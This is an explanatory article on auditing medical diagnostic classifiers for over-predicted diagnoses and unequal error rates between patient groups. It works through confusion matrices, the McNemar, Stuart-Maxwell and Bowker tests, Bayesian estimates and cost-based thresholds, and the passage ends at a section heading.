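# Auditing diagnostic classifiers for over-predicted diagnoses and unequal errors

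## Diagnostic classifiers and the two directions of error

A diagnostic classifier is a computer program that takes in information about a patient and either assigns a diagnosis or reports no disease. The information may be a chest X-ray, a set of blood results, a photograph of a skin lesion or a written case history. Like any diagnostic test, a classifier can err in two directions, by assigning a disease to someone who doesn't have it or by missing a disease in someone who does. A single accuracy figure combines these errors, so auditors count them separately to find out whether one kind is more common and whether some groups of patients are affected more than others.

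### From a score to a diagnosis

Most classifiers don't produce a diagnosis directly. They produce a score, a number that tends to be higher for patients who have the disease. A separate rule then turns the score into a diagnosis: a patient whose score reaches a fixed value, the threshold, gets the diagnosis, and everyone else doesn't. (Where there are several possible diagnoses, the classifier usually assigns whichever one scores highest. A language model may simply write out a diagnosis, with no score in view.)

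Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, built 133 two-stage classifiers for chest X-rays, skin images and retinal images. An image encoder, which is a neural network, first turns each image into a list of numbers. A simple statistical model then converts the list into a score for one finding, such as pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). To set the threshold, the researchers took images that showed the finding and had not been used in training, and picked the score that 80% of them reached. That choice fixes the rate of missed findings in advance, at about one in five, but does not control the number of false alarms.

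Newer models need a threshold too. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a model that takes an X-ray and a text prompt about whether the patient has a named condition. CheXzero learned from X-rays and their clinical reports, without labelled diagnoses, but the researchers still had to choose a threshold before they could count its errors.

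Someone chooses the threshold, and the same model makes different errors depending on that choice. A lower threshold flags more patients, so there are fewer missed cases and more false alarms. Users can sometimes change the threshold after the product ships. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that manufacturers describe any alert thresholds that users can adjust, who may adjust them, and how the manufacturer selected any preset operating points.

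### A table of 1,000 patients

An auditor counts a classifier's errors by comparing its predictions with a reference diagnosis, which the auditor treats as correct. The reference diagnosis may come from experts, medical records or later follow-up. It can itself be wrong, which causes a good deal of trouble, but we will assume for now that it is right. A confusion matrix is a table that counts patients by reference diagnosis and predicted diagnosis.

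In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill, and a classifier errs on 10% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones.

| | Classifier: ill | Classifier: healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: ill | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Reference: healthy | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The 90 healthy patients in the "ill" column are false positives, and the 10 ill patients in the "healthy" column are false negatives. Four figures follow from the table:

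- Prevalence, the share of the population that has the condition, is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.
- The false positive rate, the share of patients without the condition to whom the classifier assigns it, is 90 out of 900, or 10%.
- The false negative rate, the share of patients with the condition whom the classifier labels free of it, is 10 out of 100, also 10%. (Many papers give sensitivity instead, which is the share of ill patients that the classifier catches, here 90%.)
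- Positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, is 90 out of 180, or 50%.

Most confusion about these figures comes from mixing up denominators. The same 90 false positives make up 10% of the healthy patients and 50% of the positive results. Someone who hears that a classifier "is wrong about 10% of healthy people" may well conclude that a positive result is 90% likely to be correct, when in this population the chance is 50%.

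The unit counted in the table also varies. X-ray studies often count images rather than patients, and one patient can contribute many images. In one of the hospital collections that Lotfinia and colleagues used, the test set had 44,636 images from 11,179 patients.

### Counts and rates

This classifier is not tilted towards illness if we compare error rates, since ill and healthy patients each have a 10% risk of a wrong answer. It is tilted towards illness if we count errors, since it classifies 90 healthy patients as ill and only 10 ill patients as healthy.

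Both answers are correct, but they describe different asymmetries. A count asymmetry is a difference between the numbers of errors in each direction. A rate asymmetry is a difference between the error rates of the two classes, where each rate is the share of patients truly in that class who are misclassified. The table has a large count asymmetry but no rate asymmetry. The ninefold gap in counts exists only because there are nine healthy patients for every ill one.

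Count asymmetry also causes over-prediction, which means assigning a diagnosis to more patients than have it according to the reference. The classifier labels 180 patients ill when only 100 are. The surplus of 80 equals the false positives minus the false negatives (90 − 10), because the 90 patients correctly labelled ill appear in both totals and cancel out.

Now suppose the classifier still misses 10 of the 100 ill patients but wrongly flags only 10 of the 900 healthy ones.

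| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 90 | 10 |
| False negatives | 10 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 1.1% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| Patients labelled ill | 180 | 100 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 90% |

The number of patients the second classifier labels ill equals the number who are ill, so it makes as many false positives as false negatives. But an ill patient is nine times as likely as a healthy one to be misdiagnosed, and an auditor who looked only at the totals would miss this.

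Which asymmetry matters depends on the question. Counts matter to a clinic that must follow up every positive result, because it has to staff for 180 appointments. A patient who wants to know how likely the classifier is to miss their illness needs a rate.

Researchers have often partly chosen between the two by the time they set a threshold. Yang and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised Youden's J, which equals one minus the sum of the two error rates, so a percentage point on either rate counts equally, however many patients it represents. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, maximised the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. F1 adds false positives and false negatives as counts, so the size of each class affects it.

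### When the label is "no finding"

"Positive" and "negative" refer to a label, which may not be a disease. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained classifiers on three large public collections of chest X-rays and focused on the label "no finding", which applies to an image when none of the listed disease labels is positive. For that label, a positive result means that the classifier detected no disease, so a false positive is an ill patient whom the classifier labels healthy.

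| Patients | Counted for the label "ill" | Counted for the label "no finding" |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, labelled ill | True positive | True negative |
| Ill, labelled healthy | False negative | False positive |
| Healthy, labelled ill | False positive | False negative |
| Healthy, labelled healthy | True negative | True positive |

On the same patients, the second classifier above has a false positive rate of 1.1% for "ill" but 10% for "no finding".

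The term "false positive rate" confuses many readers because papers use it for opposite errors. Lotfinia and colleagues use it for false alarms about a disease, while an older paper by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, based partly on the same hospital collections, uses it for missed disease. Yang and colleagues switch between two rates within a single paper because they want to measure the error that leaves an ill patient untreated. They use the false negative rate for each disease label and the false positive rate for "no finding". Anyone who reads that women had a higher false positive rate has to check the label before concluding that women received too many diagnoses or too few.

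Researchers in this area avoid the problem by naming the errors after their consequences. Underdiagnosis means reporting an ill patient as healthy, and overdiagnosis means reporting a healthy patient as ill. These names stay the same whether "ill" or "healthy" is the positive label.

An image counts as "healthy", or "no finding", when it lacks the diseases on a particular list. The lists differ between collections, and one of the three shared only about half of its disease labels with the other two. In those other two, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also counted a disease as absent when its label was "uncertain" or "not mentioned". Mistaking one disease for another doesn't count as an error on the "no finding" label. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues consider this mistake potentially less harmful than underdiagnosis, because the patient still reaches a clinician who can correct it.

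The word "overdiagnosis" is ambiguous because medicine already used it for something else. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening*, a 2025 scoping review, defines it as detecting an abnormal condition that would never have harmed the person if left undiscovered. A typical case is a slow-growing tumour that would have caused no symptoms in the patient's lifetime. The diagnosis is correct, but making it harms the patient through anxiety, treatment that cannot help, and sometimes stigma or trouble with insurance.

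In a confusion matrix, such a patient is one of the 90 true positives, so studying false positive rates will not identify them. A classifier could therefore produce no false alarms and still produce a great deal of overdiagnosis in the medical sense. According to the review, clinicians cannot tell at early diagnosis which conditions are harmless.

### Two questions under the word "bias"

"Bias" causes more trouble than any of these terms, because people use it for two separate questions about a classifier.

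An audit can check whether the classifier favours some diagnosis across all patients. Barranco-Chamorro and Carrillo-García (2021) call this "classification bias" in *Techniques to Deal with Off-Diagonal Elements in Confusion Matrices*. They attribute it either to a fault in the method or to classes that overlap so that the confusion runs mostly in one direction. One of their examples is a classifier for inflammatory bowel disease, tested on 199 people who had Crohn's disease, ulcerative colitis or neither.

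| | Predicted: neither | Predicted: ulcerative colitis | Predicted: Crohn's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: neither | 37 | 1 | 15 | 53 |
| Reference: ulcerative colitis | 6 | 19 | 26 | 51 |
| Reference: Crohn's | 15 | 3 | 77 | 95 |
| Total | 58 | 23 | 118 | 199 |

The classifier predicted Crohn's disease 118 times when 95 people had it, and ulcerative colitis 23 times when 51 people had it. It misdiagnosed 26 colitis patients (51%) as having Crohn's, but only 3 Crohn's patients (3%) as having colitis. Because the error rates differ as well as the counts, the larger number of Crohn's patients in the sample cannot fully explain the imbalance. A significance test is needed to judge whether chance could produce such a gap. The table does not show whether errors differed by sex or age.

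The other question is whether error rates differ between groups of patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues define bias as a difference in performance for or against a subpopulation. One of the pneumothorax classifiers that Lotfinia and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 34% of X-rays from Asian patients without the condition and 11% of those from Hispanic or Latino patients without it. Most of those Asian patients came from one hospital and all of the Hispanic or Latino patients from another, so differences between the hospitals may explain some of the gap. Lotfinia and colleagues also caution that a statistically significant difference between groups doesn't show what caused it or, by itself, make a model unfair.

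A classifier can have either problem without the other. Suppose the 1,000 imaginary patients are split into two groups of 500, each with 50 ill members. If the first classifier makes 45 false positives and 5 false negatives in each group, it over-predicts illness badly but makes the same errors in both groups. If the second classifier's 10 false positives all fall in group A and its 10 false negatives all fall in group B, the total number of diagnoses is correct but the errors are unequal. The classifier labels 60 people ill in group A and misses nobody, while in group B it labels 40 people ill and misses a fifth of those who are. Raising the threshold for everyone would remove some of the false positives in group A, but it could not reduce the missed cases in group B and might add to them.

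The FDA draft covers both problems by defining AI bias as a potential tendency to produce incorrect results systematically, in ways that can affect safety and effectiveness for "all or a subset" of the intended patients. A single definition is reasonable for a regulator who wants to hear about either problem, but it lets a manufacturer report having checked for bias without saying which problem it checked for.

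### What an audit is, and who carries one out

An audit is an organised search for the ways in which a classifier fails. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, distinguish a single error from a failure mode, which is a tendency to make similar errors repeatedly under particular conditions. They mention a system that learned to diagnose skin cancer from the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Its overall accuracy on similar photographs could look excellent, so somebody has to look for the problem.

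The audit procedure adapts an earlier framework by Raji and colleagues, whose five steps are scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. The auditor begins with the system's intended use and the harms it might cause, then works out which components could contribute to an error. The tests that follow include looking for patterns in the errors, measuring performance separately in subgroups, and deliberately trying to make the system fail. For the two questions about bias, the core of the testing needs only one confusion matrix for all patients and one for each group. These matrices require reference diagnoses and a record of who belongs to which group.

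The system's developer or health workers who had no part in designing it can carry out the audit, and Liu and colleagues want the two to share the job. Developers can change the model, while a hospital can usually only control where and how staff use it, for instance by not using it for a type of patient on whom it performs badly.

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, which reports audits by its own researchers, warns that a hospital's internal team may have limited independence and names regulators as an alternative. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues want regulatory approval to include checks for underdiagnosis, with further assessment after deployment.

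Practice seems to lag well behind all this, at least in emergency medicine. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, recommends that hospitals repeat subgroup checks at set intervals and make a named person answerable for them. It also recommends that developers set a minimum level of performance for every subgroup in advance and block deployment for any subgroup that falls short. Only one of the reviewed studies reported subgroup performance in the recommended way, and none had set a minimum beforehand.

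## Statistical tests for over-prediction of one diagnosis

The bowel disease classifier predicted Crohn's disease too often and ulcerative colitis too rarely. Even a classifier with no tendency to over-predict any diagnosis would rarely match the reference totals exactly, so an auditor needs to know how often chance would produce gaps this large. The standard tests are decades old, and statisticians mostly use them for other purposes, such as comparing the same patients before and after a treatment. They also work on confusion matrices because each patient has two paired results, a reference diagnosis and a predicted one.

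### Marginal homogeneity and symmetry

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no real difference. It produces a p-value, the probability of seeing data at least as lopsided as the observed data if the null hypothesis were true.

The two relevant null hypotheses are marginal homogeneity and symmetry. Marginal homogeneity means that the classifier predicts each diagnosis as often as it occurs. The margins are the table's row totals, which count true cases, and its column totals, which count predictions. Symmetry is stricter and means that, for every pair of diagnoses A and B, the classifier mistakes A for B as often as it mistakes B for A.

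With only two diagnoses, symmetry and marginal homogeneity are equivalent, because the surplus of positive results equals the false positives minus the false negatives. With three or more, symmetry implies marginal homogeneity, but marginal homogeneity does not imply symmetry. Suppose a classifier mistakes ten A patients for B, ten B patients for C and ten C patients for A, and makes no other errors. Each diagnosis loses ten patients and gains ten, so all the totals are correct even though the errors are not symmetric.

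Software documentation can confuse symmetry with equal row and column totals. DescTools' *Stuart-Maxwell Marginal Homogeneity Test*, a help page for the statistics language R, gives the null hypothesis as equal probabilities for each cell and its mirror image, which is symmetry. But the test compares row and column totals, so its statistic would be exactly 0 on the circular example.

### McNemar's test for two diagnoses

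Let b be the number of false positives and c the number of false negatives. McNemar's statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The auditor compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A value above 3.84 means a p-value below 0.05. Correct predictions don't enter the formula. If errors in the two directions are equally likely, the direction of each error is like a fair coin flip. The statistic measures how far the errors depart from an even split.

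The chi-squared distribution only approximates those coin flips, and the approximation is poor when there are few of them. The exact version adds up the coin-flip probabilities directly. With n = b + c errors, it is

p = 2 × Σ C(n, k) × (1/2)ⁿ, summed from k = 0 to the smaller of b and c

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k errors out of n. (When b equals c, p is simply 1.) MedCalc's *McNemar Test*, a chapter in a statistics handbook, recommends the exact version when there are fewer than 25 errors. For moderate numbers it prefers a more cautious chi-squared formula that subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c before squaring.

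The choice between the exact and chi-squared versions of McNemar's test can change a published p-value. *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions* (Vaira, Lechien and colleagues, 2025) compared the model's benign-or-malignant decisions with those of an expert panel. The model labelled three malignant lesions benign and no benign lesions malignant. The paper reports an exact McNemar p-value of 0.083, but that is the chi-squared p-value, from a statistic of 3²/3 = 3. The exact test gives 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25.

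No split of three errors could have been significant, because even if all the errors go one way, it takes at least six to bring the exact p-value below 0.05. Vaira and colleagues warn that the test had very little power to detect a real imbalance, but in their discussion they still take the lack of a significant difference as support for the model's reliability. Three errors are too few to support that conclusion. The result also depends on which labels are compared. The same model reported a lesion in seven of the ten photographs of healthy mouths and never answered "no lesion" for any of the 100 lesions. A McNemar test of lesion against no lesion would have had a split of 7 to 0, with an exact p-value of 0.016.

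### The Stuart-Maxwell test on the bowel disease table

The Stuart-Maxwell test extends McNemar's test of totals to three or more diagnoses. It uses the surplus for each diagnosis, which is the number of predictions minus the number of true cases. In the bowel disease table, the surpluses are +5 for "neither", −28 for colitis and +23 for Crohn's.

It would be wrong to test each surplus separately and add up the results, because the surpluses depend on one another. Each colitis patient whom the classifier labels as having Crohn's lowers one total and raises another. The test allows for this with a matrix V of variances and covariances, which Sun and Yang (2008), in *Generalized McNemar's Test for Homogeneity of the Marginal Distributions*, set out along with the general formula:

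χ² = dᵀ V⁻¹ d

Here d is the list of surpluses with one diagnosis left out. The surpluses always sum to zero, so the last one adds no information, and three diagnoses give two degrees of freedom. It makes no difference which diagnosis we drop, so we drop "neither" and keep d = (−28, +23).

Each diagonal entry of V is the number of true cases plus the number of predictions minus twice the number of correct predictions. That is just a count of the errors involving that diagnosis:

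- Colitis: 51 + 23 − 2 × 19 = 36
- Crohn's: 95 + 118 − 2 × 77 = 59

The off-diagonal entry is minus the number of confusions between the two, −(26 + 3) = −29. Writing out the inverse of this two-by-two matrix gives

χ² = (59 × 28² − 2 × 29 × 28 × 23 + 36 × 23²) / (36 × 59 − 29²)

= (46,256 − 37,352 + 19,044) / 1,283

= 27,948 / 1,283

= 21.78

With two degrees of freedom, a test statistic above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level. A value of 21.78 has a p-value of about 0.00002, so chance alone would very rarely produce a gap this large between predictions and true cases.

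*Techniques to Deal with Off-Diagonal Elements in Confusion Matrices* also reports a variant, Bhapkar's test, which estimates the variances without assuming the null hypothesis is true. An auditor can calculate it from the first statistic, χ², and the sample size, N, as χ² / (1 − χ²/N), which here gives 21.78 / (1 − 21.78/199) = 24.46. Sun and Yang prefer Bhapkar's version because it is more likely to detect a real difference. The two converge in large samples, and I expect the choice would rarely change an audit's conclusion.

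### Finding the diagnosis and the confusion responsible

A significant Stuart-Maxwell result doesn't show which diagnosis is responsible. The usual follow-up is to collapse the table into a two-by-two table for each diagnosis against the rest, and run McNemar's test on each one.

| Diagnosis | True cases | Predictions | Wrongly assigned | Missed | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 53 | 58 | 21 | 16 | 0.51 |
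| Ulcerative colitis | 51 | 23 | 4 | 32 | 0.000002 |
| Crohn's disease | 95 | 118 | 41 | 18 | 0.004 |

The classifier under-predicts colitis and over-predicts Crohn's, and there is no good evidence that it over-predicts or under-predicts "neither". Running three tests makes it more likely that at least one p-value will be small by chance. A simple, strict correction is to multiply each p-value by three, which raises the one for Crohn's to about 0.011.

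These follow-up tests still don't show where the extra Crohn's diagnoses come from. For that an auditor needs Bowker's test, which tests symmetry. It applies McNemar's formula to every pair of mirror-image cells and adds the results:

χ² = Σ (nᵢⱼ − nⱼᵢ)² / (nᵢⱼ + nⱼᵢ), summed over all pairs of diagnoses i and j

where nᵢⱼ is the number of patients with diagnosis i whom the classifier gives diagnosis j.

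| Pair | First mistaken for second | Second mistaken for first | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither and colitis | 1 | 6 | 3.57 |
| Neither and Crohn's | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Colitis and Crohn's | 26 | 3 | 18.24 |

The total is 21.81 on three degrees of freedom, one for each pair of diagnoses, with a p-value of about 0.00007. Most of it comes from the imbalance between the 26 colitis patients labelled as Crohn's and the 3 Crohn's patients labelled as colitis. An exact McNemar test on those 29 patients alone gives a p-value of 0.000015.

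The whole Crohn's surplus comes from this pair too. Errors between Crohn's and "neither" cancel out, so the net gain of 23 is 26 minus 3. *Techniques to Deal with Off-Diagonal Elements in Confusion Matrices* suggests adding predictors that separate the two confused classes, here colitis and Crohn's. Better separation of bowel disease from no bowel disease might help in other ways, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the surplus.

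### When the tests find nothing

*Confidence-guided integration of otoscopy videos and tympanometry for middle ear disease diagnosis* (Lu, Langefeld and colleagues, 2026) applies both tests to a neural network that chose among six diagnoses for 104 videos of the eardrum. Using video alone, the network missed all 20 cases of retraction, where the eardrum is pulled inwards. Bowker's test gave a p-value of 0.0052 and the Stuart-Maxwell test gave 0.000015. When the researchers added a pressure measurement to settle uncertain cases, accuracy rose from 63% to 82% and the p-values rose to 0.753 and 0.309, which they report as no significant asymmetry.

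The combined system is much more accurate, but the evidence that it no longer over-predicts one diagnosis is weaker than a p-value of 0.753 makes it appear. That p-value comes from a Bowker's statistic of 11.0 on 15 degrees of freedom, one for each pair of the six diagnoses. Six of those pairs contain no errors. Stata's *symmetry* command, according to its manual, subtracts empty pairs from the degrees of freedom, which leaves nine and gives a p-value of about 0.28.

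The combined system also made only 19 errors, half as many as the video-only network, so the tests had less power. It labelled nine abnormal ears normal and two normal ears abnormal, and an exact McNemar test on that split gives p = 0.065. I suspect the system leans towards "normal", but this result doesn't settle it. The standard formulas also assume that observations are independent, but 28 of the 76 patients contributed both ears, and results from a patient's two ears are probably related.

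For sparse tables, Stata also offers an exact version of Bowker's test, which treats the counts in each pair of mirror-image cells as a separate set of fair coin flips. It is slow on large tables, but most diagnostic tables are small.

### A Bayesian alternative

The Bayesian method in *Techniques to Deal with Off-Diagonal Elements in Confusion Matrices* estimates the probability of each confusion, separately for each true diagnosis. A p-value does not give a range for these probabilities.

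Each colitis patient has a probability of receiving each of the labels "neither", "colitis" and "Crohn's", and the three probabilities sum to 1. A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over such sets of numbers. The analysis starts with a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (1, 1, 1), which makes every possible set equally plausible before any data are observed. Adding the observed counts of 6, 19 and 26 gives a posterior distribution with parameters (7, 20, 27), so the starting distribution in effect adds one imaginary patient to each count.

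Each probability taken alone then follows a Beta distribution, whose mean is its parameter divided by the total. For colitis labelled as Crohn's the mean is 27/54, or 50%. The same steps for the other rows give these results:

| Error | Observed | Posterior mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colitis labelled Crohn's | 26 of 51 (51%) | 50% | 37% to 63% |
| Crohn's labelled colitis | 3 of 95 (3%) | 4% | 1% to 9% |
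| Neither labelled Crohn's | 15 of 53 (28%) | 29% | 18% to 41% |
| Crohn's labelled neither | 15 of 95 (16%) | 16% | 10% to 24% |

The intervals for the first two errors are far apart. Since the rows are independent, an auditor can also compare the two error rates directly. The difference is 46 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 32 to 60 by a normal approximation. Even a 32-point difference would be a serious fault. A p-value of 0.000015 doesn't measure the size of the difference, because a trivial difference in a huge sample could produce the same p-value.

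The intervals also describe rates, since each row has its own denominator. The 15-against-15 split contributes nothing to Bowker's statistic, but the last two lines of the table show that someone without bowel disease may well be likelier to get a false Crohn's label than a Crohn's patient is to be missed as "neither". (The intervals overlap, so it isn't certain.)

The imaginary patients make little difference except in sparse cells. Only 1 of the 53 people without bowel disease (1.9%) received a colitis label, but the posterior mean is 3.6%, nearly double.

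Bayesian estimates are also easy to update, because the posterior from one table can be the prior for the next. *Techniques* illustrates this with a second matrix that has the same row totals, and the posterior mean for colitis labelled as Crohn's falls from 50% to 32%. I don't think an auditor should copy this step without checking that the two tables agree. The classifier labels 81% of Crohn's patients correctly in the first table and 54% in the second. The combined estimate is 67%, with a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 73%, which excludes both figures. Updating assumes that both tables share one set of error probabilities, and these two plainly don't. Unlike the first table, the second under-predicts Crohn's, with 68 predictions for the 95 patients who have it.

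### Measuring the size of the tilt

Doubling every cell in the bowel disease table would double the Stuart-Maxwell statistic to 43.6 without changing the classifier's behaviour, so an audit needs a measure of effect size alongside the test.

The simplest test is the ratio of predicted to true cases for each diagnosis. It is 1.24 for Crohn's (118/95), 0.45 for colitis (23/51) and 1.09 for neither (58/53). A ratio of 1 means the classifier predicted the right number of cases, though individual predictions may still be wrong.

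Another measure is the share of errors that go in one direction. In 26 of the 29 confusions between colitis and Crohn's (90%), the prediction was Crohn's. This measure works well when the classes have a natural order. *Trajectory-aware risk stratification of oral lichen planus*, a 2026 test of a language model that also reads images, compared the model's risk levels with those of experts in 300 cases of a chronic mouth disease. The model got 71 wrong, and in 70 of those (98.6%) it rated the patient's risk lower than the experts had. The overall error rate of 23.7% does not show that nearly all the errors went in one direction.

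For tables with many classes, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) use three indices in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*. They first divide each row by its total to get rates, then compare each rate with the rate for the same two classes swapped.

- Breadth is the share of class pairs whose two rates differ.
- Strength is the average size of the difference among those pairs.
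- Global magnitude sets the correct predictions to zero, subtracts the table's mirror image from it, and divides the overall size of the result by the overall size of the errors. "Size" here means the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Global magnitude ranges from 0, for a symmetric table, to √2 (about 1.41), when every confusion goes only one way. It is 1.16 for the bowel disease table. The table's strength is 0.23, meaning that opposite error rates differ by 23 percentage points on average, but the three individual gaps are 48, about 13 and about 10 points.

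Breadth is 1, the maximum, but this is uninformative here because Caglar and colleagues count any difference above one in a trillion between two rates. In a small sample, almost any pair of diagnoses that the classifier ever confuses will exceed that threshold.

Breadth is more useful with the 16 classes of everyday objects that these indices were designed for. The human participants had small asymmetries across many pairs of classes (71% of pairs, average difference 0.04), while neural networks had larger ones in fewer pairs (54%, average 0.14). Two systems can therefore have a similar global figure for quite different reasons. An auditor would want to know whether a classifier has small asymmetries across many pairs of diagnoses or heavily over-predicts one diagnosis, and a single index can't distinguish the two.

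### Why the results depend on who is in the sample

The McNemar, Bowker and Stuart-Maxwell tests are limited mainly because they compare counts rather than error rates. The first of the two hypothetical classifiers tested on 1,000 patients has equal error rates, but its 90 false positives and 10 false negatives give a McNemar's statistic of 80²/100 = 64, which is very strong evidence of asymmetry. The second has very unequal error rates, but its statistic is 0 because it has as many false positives as false negatives. Someone who used McNemar's test to check for equal error rates would therefore reject the first classifier and not the second.

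Changing the sample changes the verdict on the same classifier. Here is the first one again, always with 10% error rates and 1,000 patients:

| Prevalence | False positives | False negatives | McNemar's χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 10 | 64 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | 90 | 64, in the opposite direction |

If a classifier makes both false positive and false negative errors, its expected counts balance at only one prevalence, which equals the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. At that prevalence, the classifier would pass the test despite its errors.

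With three diagnoses, too, there is a mix of patients at which the number of predictions for each diagnosis matches the number of true cases. Given the bowel disease classifier's error rates, that mix is about 34% neither, 4% colitis and 62% Crohn's. In such a sample, the classifier would satisfy marginal homogeneity while still labelling half of the colitis patients as having Crohn's, because there would be so few of these patients that the 3% of Crohn's patients labelled as having colitis would nearly offset them.

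A clinic can still use the count tests to plan its workload, provided that the sample resembles its own patients. The result may not hold for patients who differ from the sample. In the bowel disease sample, 73% of people had one of the two diseases, a far higher share than in general practice.

### Testing rates instead

To compare two opposite error rates, an auditor can use the ordinary test for two independent proportions, because the two denominators contain different patients. With error rates p₁ and p₂ among n₁ and n₂ patients, and p the error rate in both classes combined, the statistic is

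z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. (Fisher's exact test does the same job when the counts are small.) For the first hypothetical classifier z is 0, and for the second it is 6.0 in size, so the verdicts are the reverse of McNemar's.

On the bowel disease table, the test compares 26 of 51 colitis patients with 3 of 95 Crohn's patients and gives z = 6.9. This asymmetry between colitis and Crohn's appears in both the counts and the rates. Between "neither" and Crohn's, the counts are equal at 15 each, but the rates are 28% and 16%, which gives z = 1.8 and a p-value of about 0.07.

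Over-prediction can also be measured with rates across the whole table. *On the Normalization of Confusion Matrices* (Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) explains that dividing each row by its total approximates the table that a test set with equal numbers of cases in each class would produce. The result stays roughly the same whatever the mix of classes in the original sample, as long as each class has enough cases to give stable rates.

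Each column of the rescaled table then sums to the ratio of predictions to true cases in that balanced population. The ratio is 15/53 + 26/51 + 77/95 = 1.60 for Crohn's and 0.42 for colitis. The rows are independent, so the variance of each ratio is the sum of p(1 − p)/n over the three rates in its column. This gives approximate 95% intervals of 1.40 to 1.80 for Crohn's and 0.28 to 0.57 for colitis, both well away from 1. The raw ratio for Crohn's was only 1.24 because Crohn's patients made up nearly half of the original sample, which partly hid the over-prediction.

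Erbani and colleagues also propose rescaling rows and columns together until every total is the same. This suits their aim of finding which classes the model has difficulty distinguishing. It would be a mistake in this kind of audit, because making the column totals equal erases the over-prediction the auditor is looking for.

Researchers can also balance the sample from the start. Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, tested models on 45 videos for each of 11 emotions. When classes are the same size, equal counts mean equal rates, so the tests no longer conflict. But the raw totals no longer predict how many positive results a real clinic would see.

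### McNemar's test as a comparison of two classifiers

Most medical papers that report McNemar's test use it to compare two tests or two classifiers on the same patients, not to check for over-prediction. Both uses share the same formula but enter different counts into it.

MedCalc gives an example with 85 patients suspected of having a blood clot in a deep vein. Fifteen tested positive on a blood test and negative on ultrasound, and four tested negative on the blood test and positive on ultrasound, for an exact p-value of 0.019. So the blood test flags more patients, but without a reference diagnosis we can't tell whether it finds more clots or raises more false alarms. If we replace the ultrasound with a reference diagnosis, we get the over-prediction test.

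Other papers compare correctness. *Artificial Intelligence for Diagnosing Normal Anatomical Variants and Pathological Oral Mucosal Lesions* used McNemar's test to compare the accuracy of ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 on the same cases. Here b is the number of cases that only ChatGPT-4o got right, and c is the number that only ChatGPT-5 got right. *Deep Learning-Based Dental Caries Diagnosis on Panoramic Radiographies* compared an AI model with human readers by running McNemar's test twice, once on their decisions and once on whether those decisions were correct. It treated the second test as the main comparison.

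A test that compares two classifiers' correctness can miss over-prediction of any size. Suppose one classifier makes 50 errors, all false positives, and another makes 50 errors on different patients, all false negatives. Each is correct on 50 patients that the other gets wrong, so the p-value is 1. When each classifier is tested separately against the reference diagnosis, its 50 errors all fall in the same direction.

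## How thresholds, prevalence and error costs produce asymmetry

A significant test result shows that a classifier over-predicts a diagnosis, but over-prediction isn't always a fault. If missing a disease does far more harm than a false alarm, a well-designed classifier may have to make many more false alarms than misses. An auditor therefore has to find out whether someone chose this imbalance or whether it arose unintentionally from training or a change of hospital.

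### The threshold that minimises expected cost

Take a patient whose probability of being ill is p. Labelling this patient ill is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. Labelling the patient healthy has an expected cost of p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. The "ill" label is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

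The right-hand side is the threshold that minimises expected cost. If a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Only the ratio matters, so the absolute cost of a missed cancer isn't needed, though a patient, a hospital and an insurer may well disagree about the ratio. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) derives the threshold with each cost defined as the extra harm of the wrong decision over the right one for the same patient.

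The formula works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the patients with a predicted probability of 10% are ill. Even perfect calibration doesn't prevent over-prediction. Imagine 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, and a scan finding that appears in 60% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones.

| | Ill | Healthy | Probability of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding present | 60 | 180 | 25% |
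| Finding absent | 40 | 720 | 5% |

A perfectly calibrated classifier gives each patient a 25% or 5% probability of illness, depending on a single finding. With a threshold of 0.1, it labels 240 patients ill when only 100 are. It makes 180 false alarms and 40 misses, so McNemar's statistic is 140²/220 = 89. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 9, these errors cost 180 + 9 × 40 = 540. No other rule based on this finding costs less, and labelling everyone healthy or everyone ill would cost 900.

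The error rates are asymmetric in the opposite direction, since the classifier misses 40% of ill patients and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones. An auditor can't infer the intended error costs from either asymmetry.

### Correcting the odds for a new prevalence

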